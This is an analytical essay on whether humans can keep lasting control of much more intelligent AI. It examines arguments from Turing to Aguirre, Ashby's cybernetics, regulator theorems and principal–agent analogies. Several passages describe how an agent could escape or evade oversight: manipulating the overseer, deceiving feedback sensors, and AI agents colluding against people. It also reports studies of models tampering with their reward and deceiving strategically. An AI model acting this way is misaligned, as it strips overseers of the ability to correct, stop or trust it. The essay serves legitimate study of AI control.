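# Can a less intelligent agent keep control of a more intelligent one? Gaps in prediction, abstraction, learning speed and goal achievement

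## The claim, its terms and its premises

Many writers on AI risk believe that people could not keep lasting control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The claim is about a relation between two minds, so it should apply to any unequal pair, and much of the support for it comes from other pairs: adults and children, humans and apes, slaves and the owners who depended on them. It is separate from the claim that advanced AI would destroy humanity, because someone could accept that people would lose control and still expect the machines to behave well afterwards.

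Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI risk, offered an analogy in 2023 that AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reproduces. An eight-year-old with no adult ally inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply, some honest and some not. The boy can hold interviews, set work trials and ask for references, but a dishonest applicant knows how to seem reasonable in all of them. The boy has formal power because he owns the firm, but he can't tell when to use it. Cotra meant him to stand for people who train a system smarter than themselves by rewarding whatever looks good to them. The analogy understates their difficulty in that the boy will grow up and the gap will close, but overstates it in that he has no allies, while human overseers may well have some.

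### Terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The overseer is the human or machine that tries to keep an agent within bounds. Control is the overseer's ongoing ability to set, limit, correct and stop what the agent does, whatever the agent wants.

That last clause separates control from alignment, which is the match between an agent's aims and those of the people it serves. A steward may run an estate exactly as its owner wishes, but an owner who cannot dismiss him does not control him. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) instead treats alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety measures might control even a misaligned system. Under the stricter definition, alignment is not sufficient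 either, because an aligned agent accepts correction only as long as its aims favour doing so. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reserves "control" for preventing failures and uses "oversight" mostly for detecting and repairing them. The dispute about superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) involves both, because oversight cannot repair an irreversible failure.

"Intelligence" causes more trouble. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write the measure as a sum:

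Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and simpler environments, which have a smaller K, count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula can define intelligence but not test for it in practice. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objects to measuring skill alone, because a designer can produce skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how much new ability a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge, with more credit for tasks unlike those it has seen before.

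The choice of definition matters because each one makes a different part of the argument easy. Legg and Hutter's almost guarantees that the more intelligent agent is better at reaching goals. But their measure averages over environments, so an agent could score higher overall and still lose to its overseer in the one environment where the two contend over an off switch. Chollet's definition guarantees that the more intelligent agent learns faster, but not that it is better at getting its way. A slow learner with a huge stock of prepared skills could outmanoeuvre a quick learner who starts with little. A writer who switches between the two definitions can make the agent seem ahead in both learning speed and goal achievement when the evidence supports a lead in only one.

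### From Turing to Aguirre

The earliest statements already disagree about how useful an off switch would be. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them, and ended by saying that he expected machines to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a different passage by Turing, from 1951, which imagines people keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing did not ask how anyone would recognise those moments, and he thought that our species would feel humbled even if the machines stayed subservient.

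Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), granted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may sooner or later be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour. He worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished. To avert a disaster, the operator needs an action that would change the machine's course and must learn in time that the action is needed. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

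Wiener's evidence that machines can surpass their makers was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of the people who made them. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because the programmer could still have switched the program off. A passage on slavery in the same article is closer to the modern claim. Owners want a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and wholly obedient, and Wiener thought they could not have both: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have steered their less intelligent Roman masters.

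Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good was enthusiastic and held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors quote this condition more often than they examine it. The condition depends on the machine being aligned, because Good was relying on the machine itself to supply the means of control.

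In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against trying to control a superhuman machine by confining it and using only its answers. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he thought, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly weaker than an unrestricted version, and that competition would then favour the unrestricted one. This economic argument holds up better than his case against confinement, which rests on intuition about a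 thought experiment, because it does not require the machine to outwit anybody.

Vinge remarked that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of chimpanzees. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) make the now familiar comparison with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. Russell uses "the gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. The comparison shows that a less intelligent species can lose its say over its own future even if no one wishes it harm. But it is weak evidence about whether humans could control such machines, because gorillas did not design humans, choose what humans would want,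 test early versions of them or control their power supply. The dispute is over whether advantages of that kind would be enough.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has stated the claim most bluntly. The executive summary of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* asks "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" and answers that nobody can. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would let engineers build very capable systems that lack one of the three. His later essay "Control Inversion" (2025) sets out five conditions for meaningful control and argues that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them instead of granting it.

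### The argument in premises

These authors stress different things, but their reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. To keep lasting control of an agent, an overseer must foresee what it will do, understand why, keep pace with it, and set limits that it will not get around.
2. An agent more intelligent than its overseer is ahead on all four counts.
3. The agent's aims differ somewhere from the overseer's.
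4. The gaps reinforce one another.

Therefore the overseer's control fails in time.

Premise 1 requires the overseer to foresee and understand the agent well enough, but premise 2 establishes only that the agent does these things better than the overseer. An overseer could be worse on every count and still be good enough, as an auditor may catch a fraudulent trader without being able to trade. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the gaps are large enough to push the overseer below the threshold in premise 1. Premise 4 is meant to help by combining several tolerable gaps into one intolerable one. The words "in time" add the assumption that the agent stays in operation long enough, and with enough freedom, for a difference in aims to matter.

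Some versions of the claim assume less. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out an argument in which people hand most decisions to AI systems because they benefit from the systems' competence, and the systems gain control of other decisions by manipulating situations. Control of the future then passes to the machines, and the result is bad because their values differ from ours. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a similar process, in which machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions and even companionship, without any coordinated bid for power. In these accounts, misaligned aims affect how harmful the loss of control is but don't cause it.

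People who reject the conclusion mostly dispute different premises. Those who see control as an engineering problem dispute premise 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that bounded permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of the control without anyone approving each action, so control belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines. A bank, for example, can limit what its clerks sign for without foreseeing what each clerk will do. AI Impacts records a blunter objection, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them. The observation is fair, but nearly all of that software was narrow or had no aims of its own. Aguirre's three properties explain why this record may be a poor guide to systems that combine them.

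Critics of premise 2 doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which one party can be ahead everywhere. Wiener shared this doubt. He expected that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain beat the machine, though that level might keep rising. Researchers on scalable oversight, who try to help weaker supervisors judge stronger systems reliably, accept that an unaided person falls behind but argue that the overseer can have help. Alignment researchers hope to make premise 3 false, or false enough that the remaining differences do little harm.

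Designers of layered safeguards doubt premise 4 because, if each check fails for its own reasons, an agent that slips past one will probably meet another. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the best argument that checks can fail together. It tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements. Five, including accountability and freedom from domination, come from theories of political institutions. The sixth, that people can correct the authority or shut it down, comes from AI safety research. These requirements work as separate checks on a central bank or a court, whose expertise exceeds the public's by a limited amount. When the gap in ability is radical, they weaken together because they all depend on the same capacity to see what the institution is doing. Rost's argument is conceptual and concerns machines in positions of authority,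 so it supports premise 4 only for large gaps, and it does not specify how large.

At the other end, some accept the argument more or less whole. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible, since nobody could regain control or change its goals. Members of this school treat premise 3 as the only one people can do anything about, and only before the system is switched on. Aguirre is more pessimistic, because he thinks many of the risks would remain even if alignment were solved.

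Current systems support parts of this claim, some more strongly than others. In 2025 Aguirre judged that AI already beat people on many general tests but lagged in continual learning, planning and originality. The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues grades the evidence more carefully. It draws on 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, but covers systems only up to mid-2025, a generation behind the newest. Two studies found that models got around limits, going from gaming simple tasks to tampering with their own reward, which was rare but happened despite the standard countermeasures. Seven assessments of strategic deception also lean towards finding it, though artificial prompts may have produced the behaviour. Two studies conflict on whether systems can copy themselves and spread, and the evidence leans against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its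 own circumstances. The review's overall verdict is "weakly plausible", a grade of the evidence, not a probability, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. None of the eight properties covers how a system's concepts or speed of learning compare with an overseer's. Machines have operated faster than people since Wiener's day, but a lead in prediction, abstraction, learning speed and goal achievement at once, across the whole range of human affairs, is still conjecture on this evidence, and studies of mid-2025 systems cannot show how near it is.

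## What controlling something requires

Premise 1 would be easy to defend if only an agent at least as intelligent as a superintelligence could limit it. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes this claim and builds a short proof on it. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. If people solved the control problem, at least one of them could limit what it can do. That person would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof is valid, so its soundness depends on whether limiting a superintelligence requires at least equal intelligence.

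Rudnick concedes that the step fails as a general rule. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects an ant and makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and spreads to other ants. Biologists found the fungus in the ant's muscles but not in its brain, so it seems to act on the body directly without changing what the ant wants. Rudnick therefore restricts the rule to superintelligences. The fungus is then no longer a counterexample, but nobody has a superintelligence to test the rule on, so no observed case can support it either. A locked door also limits people, although it has no intelligence. Premise 1 therefore needs an account of what limiting an agent involves that explains why it takes intelligence.

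### Aguirre's five conditions

Aguirre counts an AI system as under meaningful human control only if people can understand what it does and why, change its goals, keep its behaviour within boundaries, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could stay in control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling any AI system. They could also lose that control because of AI far below superintelligence. Aguirre's list fits this report's question better because it concerns power over the agent itself.

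Most of his conditions combine a means of control with a judgement about when and how to use it, and only the judgement requires ability anywhere near the agent's. Shutdown is the simplest means. A technician can shut the agent down by cutting the power to its data centre, without understanding what the machines are doing, provided the agent has not copied itself elsewhere. Knowing when to cut the power is harder, as Turing implied when he wrote of "strategic moments". But an overseer can avoid some of that difficulty by making shutdown the default, so that the agent runs for a fixed term and stops unless someone renews it.

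Rost describes an arrangement of this kind in the Roman Republic, where a dictator held full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Other Romans could tell when a dictator's term was up without matching his skill as a general, but the limit still had to be enforced. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to social expectations and to consequences that a dictator had reason to fear. Julius Caesar later took the office for life.

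In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) try to specify what control requires of the agent. They formally define "shutdown instructability", a variant of corrigibility, the property of following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They prove that an agent with shutdown instructability shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. The condition on influence is essential because a more intelligent agent could otherwise leave the off switch alone and manipulate the person who controls it.

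Overriding an agent's decisions is similar to shutting it down but happens more often. The overseer must either recognise bad decisions in time or block every decision until someone approves it, which causes delays. How much understanding it takes to enforce a boundary depends on what the boundary forbids. A firewall can stop an agent from sending data outside a network regardless of what the data means, but a ban on manipulating the staff needs someone who can recognise manipulation. Changing an agent's goals does not take equal intelligence either, because developers already change how their models behave by training them further. It is harder to confirm that the agent has adopted the new goal and has not just learned to act as if it had.

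The remaining condition is comprehensibility, which Rost says can fail in two ways. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the means to see it, and incomprehensible if they could see all of it and still not follow it. Only the second depends on a gap in ability. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, was a simple statistical model, but it was opaque because its developer claimed trade-secret protection. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing, with warnings about its limits, and never obtained its workings. So people can fail to meet Aguirre's first condition, comprehensibility, even with a system far less intelligent than they are. In some cases they can also keep control without full comprehension, as when a patient who knows no pharmacology stops taking a drug. How much an overseer needs to comprehend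 depends on how far the other four conditions rely on judgement.

### How many responses an overseer needs

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, gave a more principled reason why a limited overseer might fail. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) sets out the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct states or actions available. A regulator faces a disturbance and chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. The table below uses letters to show the outcome of each combination of four disturbances and four responses.

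| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | d | b |
| 2 | b | d | a | c |
| 3 | c | a | b | d |
| 4 | d | b | c | a |

Suppose the regulator wants outcome a. If it has only response 1, all four outcomes can occur. With responses 1 and 2, it can narrow them to a and b by using response 1 for disturbances 1 and 2, and response 2 for disturbances 3 and 4. It needs all four responses to get a every time. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Four equally likely disturbances carry two bits of uncertainty, and a choice between two responses can remove only one bit.

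Writers on AI apply the law by treating the agent's actions as the disturbances and the overseer as the regulator. A more intelligent agent can find more ways to act, so an overseer with a fixed set of responses will be unable to counter some of them. The overseer's position is worse than in Ashby's table, where the disturbances are not chosen to defeat the regulator. For example, a regulator with only responses 1 and 2 gets outcome a for half of the disturbances. An agent that knew this and wanted to prevent a would produce disturbance 2 or 4 every time, reducing the regulator's success rate to zero.

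However, the bound depends on no letter appearing twice in any column of the table, which means that no single response turns two disturbances into the same outcome. Many real responses do. Cutting the power, for example, gives the outcome "stopped" from almost any state the agent is in, which in the table would be a column of identical letters. If one response can bring as many as k disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes shrinks by a factor of k. The number of responses needed also depends on which outcomes the regulator will accept. One that would accept either a or b needs only two responses. An overseer with a few blunt responses can therefore satisfy the law if it wants only to avoid disaster, but not if it wants to steer the agent to one exact result.

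Variety also differs from intelligence. Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four aspects of control, along with goal-setting, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and agreement between the goals of a system's parts. In their account, requisite variety includes the physical power to intervene, how often the system can do so, and whether its decisions use that power. An unintelligent overseer may therefore have enough variety if it can intervene in many ways, and even a very intelligent one has none without access to the machine.

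A regulator needs information as well as levers. Even with all four responses in the table, it has to know which disturbance it faces. If it can't tell the four apart, it can do no better by switching between responses than by repeating one of them. Ashby therefore also described the law as a limit on communication, meaning that a regulator can remove only as much uncertainty as its information channel allows. When an agent conceals what it is doing, its overseer is probably limited more by information than by the range of available responses.

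### Regulators and models

If an overseer must match its responses to the agent's behaviour, it may need an internal model of the agent. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 article by Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant, seemed to prove the theorem stated in its title. The proof establishes much less than the claim it is often cited for, that nobody can control what they cannot model.

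Conant and Ashby judge a regulator by the entropy, or uncertainty, of the outcome, with lower entropy being better. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state of the system, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of those outcomes is already more common overall. So in the best regulator, every response it uses for a given state leads to the same outcome, and the simplest version uses only one response for each state. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and this function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model".

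The function can be trivial. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response, such as a lid that keeps things in a box, counts as a model of the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to remember or infer anything.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out these faults in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger result with a different set-up. His regulator first receives incomplete evidence about the system and stores a summary of it. Later it learns which of many possible tasks it has to perform, and it must choose an action using only the summary and the task. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the evidence implies about the system matters to at least one of them. Then the smallest summary that allows the best choice in every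 task contains the probability of each possible state of the system, given the evidence. That is a model in the ordinary sense. The regulator needs it because it doesn't know its task in advance, whereas a regulator with a single known task can discard most of the evidence.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a related result in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). If an agent can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals and succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would, anyone could recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. Their procedure offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a certain change happen at most r times in n attempts or making it happen more than r times. The value of r at which the agent switches goals reveals how likely it takes the change to be. The recovered model becomes more accurate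 as the agent gets closer to the best possible performance and as it can handle longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals need not contain such a model. The proof assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent can observe all of it, and neither is true in real deployments.

By this result, an agent that handles long and varied goals has a good model of its surroundings in some form. Those surroundings probably include the overseer's habits, which should worry the overseer. The theorem requires the overseer to have such a model only if its own task is equally broad.

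A thermostat is the standard example of a narrow controller. *Book Review* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about the theory that the brain works in a similar way, describes a thermostat set to 70 degrees that turns on the heater when the room gets much colder and the air conditioner when it gets much warmer. The essay compares this to a driver keeping a steady distance from the car in front by speeding up or slowing down a little whenever that car does. Neither task requires predicting the weather or where the other car is going. In Ashby's terms, an open window, a cold front and a room full of guests are different disturbances, but they all reach the thermostat as a change in one number, and two responses are enough. In Wentworth's terms, the thermostat has one task, which is known in advance.

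So holding one variable steady does not require predicting everything, and premise 1 is false if it means that control always requires foreseeing what the controlled thing will do. An overseer who could reduce the job to a few such variables, say an agent's spending, network traffic and use of computing power, would need much less insight than the premise requires. But feedback corrects an error only after the error has begun, which is why Ashby held that a regulator of this kind can never be perfect, and why it suits errors that start small and can be undone. Feedback can also be deceived. The weather does not try to fool a thermostat, but someone who wants the room cold can hold a match under the sensor. Similarly, an agent that wants to spend more can move its purchases to an unmeasured account, and the overseer then again needs some idea of what the agent might try next.

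### Control that has to last

The argument concerns lasting control, and small risks add up over time. Suppose control holds on any given day with probability 0.999, failures are independent, and a single failure is irreversible. The chance that control survives a year is 0.999^365, or about 0.69. It is more likely than not to fail before the end of the second year, and its chance of surviving ten years is about 0.026. A 0.99 chance of lasting ten years would require a daily failure rate of about one in 360,000.

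Calculations like this lead some authors to demand perfect safety. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) predicts that people will achieve "safer" AI but never completely safe AI, and argues that anything less than complete safety is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. Any constant risk of irreversible failure, however small, becomes a near certainty over a long enough period. But this is equally true of nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the point does not depend on the agent's intelligence. Intelligence matters because it affects the size of the daily risk and the assumptions in the calculation.

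The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. If developers learned enough from each year's near misses to halve the daily risk every year, starting from one in a thousand, control would have a 0.48 chance of lasting forever. If the agent improved faster than its safeguards did, the risk would rise and the ten-year figure would overstate the chance of keeping control. The calculation also assumes that each day's outcome is independent of the others, which is doubtful. An agent that fails to open a lock on the first day will probably fail on the second for the same reason, so many safe days may amount to repeating the same test. Once the agent has learned how to open the lock, it will probably succeed on later days too.

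Whether failures can be reversed matters most. Suppose failures still occur on one day in a thousand, but overseers notice and repair most of them before they do lasting damage.

| Share of failures that become irreversible | Chance that control lasts one year | Chance that it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.026 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.964 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.996 | 0.964 |

Catching 99 failures in 100 improves the ten-year figure as much as preventing 99 in 100 would, though with some interruptions. If each repair takes ten days on average, the overseer lacks proper control about 1% of the time. People run most dangerous technology this way, and being able to catch and repair failures is one reason an overseer need not foresee everything.

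Chin and colleagues add that control exists at several levels, and that an overseer can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a manager who has lost track of one department can still close it. But the table assumes that the share of failures caught is the same whichever agent is failing. An agent that caused its own escapes would favour those the overseer was least likely to notice, and the share of these that become irreversible could approach 100%. An overseer that can repair failures therefore doesn't have to predict as well as premise 1 requires, but it has to be better at detecting them.

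### Weaker parties in charge

People have long experience of controlling those who are stronger or more expert than they are. Economists study one version of this as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal (an owner, say) relies on an agent (a manager) whose interests differ and who knows things the principal doesn't. Bostrom applied the idea to AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of his book, separates the familiar problem of getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes from the problem of getting an AI to carry out its developer's wishes. It warns that developers cannot rely on observing the AI's behavior to solve the second problem, though observation is the method principals use most.

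A company's board often knows less than the experts it employs, but it can oversee them by commissioning outside audits, comparing results with those of other firms, and dismissing people. A board with expertise of its own can still fail. An accounting professor chaired the audit committee at the energy company Enron, yet the board allowed the chief financial officer to run partnerships that traded with the company and helped hide its debts until it collapsed in 2001. The directors lacked information and the will to ask for it. Enron is evidence that comparable intelligence is not sufficient for control. It does not seem necessary either, since many boards manage well enough while knowing less than their experts.

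Civilian governments control armies that could overthrow them. They pay the soldiers, choose the generals and keep more than one armed service, and an officer who plans a coup cannot be sure that others will follow. Control sometimes fails. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts by soldiers or other insiders to seize power, about half of them successful. An army's advantage over a government is force, however. Generals who could also outdo ministers at law, finance and public persuasion would be much more worrying, and would be a better test of whether a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one.

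The economist Joshua Gans also makes power the deciding factor. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he treats the control problem as a superintelligent version of the principal–agent problem. It arises when an AI's interests differ from its creator's, the AI wants more resources than are held by parties no stronger than its creator, and the AI has more power than its creator. An agent could be far more intelligent than its owner without having more power. Gans also points out that an AI that makes a more powerful one faces the same control problem as a human would. Under the assumptions of his model, an AI whose only goal was to produce paperclips would decline to switch on a second AI built to accumulate power, because the second would take everything and return nothing. This is reassuring only if an AI cannot gain power without creating a separate agent.

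*What Can the Principal–Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, responds in part to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that this branch of economics gives no support to the fear that agency problems become disastrous as agents get smarter. Carlier and Davidson found that the literature settles little either way, because its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal. In a typical model, the agent has one private advantage, such as knowing how hard it worked, but both parties otherwise understand the situation. The principal knows what the agent could do, designs a contract accordingly, and can count on somebody to enforce it. The dispute about superintelligence concerns agents that can think of actions the principal has never considered and that may be beyond the reach of a court. Carlier and Davidson saw more promise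 in using principal–agent models to estimate "agency rents", the extra gains that agents extract from those they work for. The lack of models of very capable agents reflects what economists chose to study, and isn't evidence that such agents are manageable. The finding therefore removes one argument against premise 1, but doesn't support the premise.

Unlike these pairs, a mother and her baby have a gap in every ability that premise 1 mentions. The baby can't predict its mother, follow her reasoning, keep up with her or set limits that she couldn't get around, but in most cases she still feeds it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns of their dangers, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that this was the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He proposed that developers build something like a maternal instinct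 into AI.

Whether this refutes premise 1 depends on what counts as control. The definition used by Chin and colleagues allows goals that nobody has put into words, and by that definition the baby does fairly well, since what it wants tends to happen. If control has to hold whatever the mother wants, the baby has none. Its crying works because she already cares, and if she did not, the baby could do nothing about it, though other adults sometimes can. Hinton's example is evidence that a being can do well without control when a stronger one has suitable aims. It supports alignment and challenges premise 3, but not premise 1. Evolution and upbringing gave the mother her instinct before the baby arrived, whereas the developers in Hinton's proposal would have to install it themselves and check that it had worked.

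### Bounded and radical asymmetry

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre extends his claim from individuals to institutions, arguing that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. Rost's distinction between bounded and radical asymmetry is the most careful attempt to explain why institutions that can control experts and generals might not be able to control a superintelligence. An asymmetry is bounded as long as the overseer can still judge the agent's performance for itself, and becomes radical when the overseer's ability to judge is too weak to keep the earlier checks working.

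Central banks are Rost's main example of the bounded kind. With the help of staff economists, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question a bank's leaders and replace them, even when the bank explains itself badly. In other institutions, much can depend on luck even when the gap is small. National parliaments in the European Union can object to a draft law on the ground that the matter belongs at national level, and in 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew it but cited a lack of support among governments, and it could have kept the proposal despite the objections.

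If a superintelligent agent took the bank's place, the joint failure that Rost predicts would affect each of these checks. The legislature might see every figure but be unable to work out what the agent caused. It might question the agent but be unable to evaluate the answers, and it could not use its power of dismissal sensibly without knowing whether anything had gone wrong. Of Rost's six requirements, legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination share this weakness most directly, because each requires the overseer to understand, evaluate or contest what the agent does. The other three can fail in other ways. For example, an agent's authority may spread beyond its assigned field because legislatures keep giving more work to whatever performs best, even though every step is properly authorised.

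Checks can provide much less protection when they share a weakness. If three checks each miss one dangerous act in ten, for unrelated reasons, one dangerous act in a thousand gets past all three. If they all rely on the same overwhelmed committee and so miss the same acts, one in ten gets past, and the second and third checks add nothing. These figures are illustrative, since Rost gives none.

Rost anticipates the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the same standards. A more troubling circularity is that "radical" describes a gap that disables the overseer's judgement, so checks that need this judgement fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. This does not show that any particular lead in intelligence is radical. A very intelligent agent's lead might remain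 bounded in a field where results are clear and appear quickly, while a modest lead might be radical in a field where results are slow and disputed. Judging whether a gap is bounded or radical therefore requires some account of what the overseer can observe, not just the size of the gap in ability.

Along those lines, Rost suggests confining such an agent to areas where people can assess it by outcomes, which would put the overseer in something like the thermostat's position. Rost adds that this could fail if the agent models its overseers well enough to anticipate the measures they will use and shape them in advance. Rost also suggests having several agents check one another, so that not every check has the human committee's weakness. That would restore some independence, provided the agents do not share blind spots or cooperate against the people relying on them.

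## Predicting what a smarter agent will do

The prediction gap is the difference between how well an agent predicts its overseer and how well the overseer predicts the agent. Rost's warning about an agent that anticipates its overseers concerns the first side. The second looks worse for the overseer. A short argument shows that nobody can predict a smarter agent's exact moves, though control depends more on other kinds of prediction.

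### Vinge's principle

People cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, calls this "Vinge's principle". Vinge ran into the problem as a novelist when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. The standard example of the principle is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Someone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built it to play better than they did.

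Chess suits the principle unusually well because every player can make any legal move, so anyone who knows the best move can play it. A tennis coach, by contrast, may know where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve. The principle only rules out predicting every move. A beginner can foresee that Deep Blue will recapture after losing its queen, and a game may have many such obvious moves. But the moves the beginner fails to foresee are probably the ones that decide the game.

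### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecast of Deep Blue's next move can be well calibrated and still contain almost no information. At the start of a game, for example, there are twenty legal moves. A spectator who gives each one a 5% probability is certain to be well calibrated, because exactly one of the twenty will be played.

Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that chooses each move at random, using the probabilities the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move whichever player is moving. But a sensible opponent would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

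A made-up example shows how the two expectations fit together. Suppose that in every position the forecast puts a total of 10% on serious blunders that the spectator can't tell from good moves. Over forty moves, RandomBlue has a chance of 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, of avoiding them all. Deep Blue avoids nearly all of them because it calculates where they lead. A spectator with unlimited time to calculate would give the blunders no probability, and the difference between the players would disappear. Real spectators have to rely on the belief that whatever Deep Blue chooses will probably turn out to be good, and their move-by-move probabilities leave this belief out.

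This belief also changes how an opponent should react to a surprise. If RandomBlue makes a move the opponent gave a low probability, it has probably drawn a bad move, and the opponent should expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue must have rated the move above every alternative, including the one the opponent thought best. The opponent may have overrated that alternative, but more likely missed a strength of the surprising move.

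Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of an agent's actions but more sure of their outcome. This can happen even when we don't know the agent's goal. Someone who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

An overseer who knows that an agent is competent and what it is trying to achieve can decide whether to switch it on, what goal to give it and whether to compete with it, because these decisions depend only on outcomes. The same knowledge isn't enough to decide where to put safeguards, because that depends on how the agent will pursue its goal. Nor is it enough to predict what damage the agent will do along the way. If the agent's goal conflicts with the overseer's, an overseer who is confident in the agent's success also has reason to expect their own goal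 to fail.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. In an essay for an AI risk contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that overseers of modern systems will not know their systems' goals in this way. They require an overseer to predict only whether an agent's actions will lead to acceptable outcomes, not what every action will be. The standard for an acceptable outcome could be as modest as "humanity survives". Some people think that knowing the agent's goal is enough to predict this, and in reply Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish three things that "goal" might mean.

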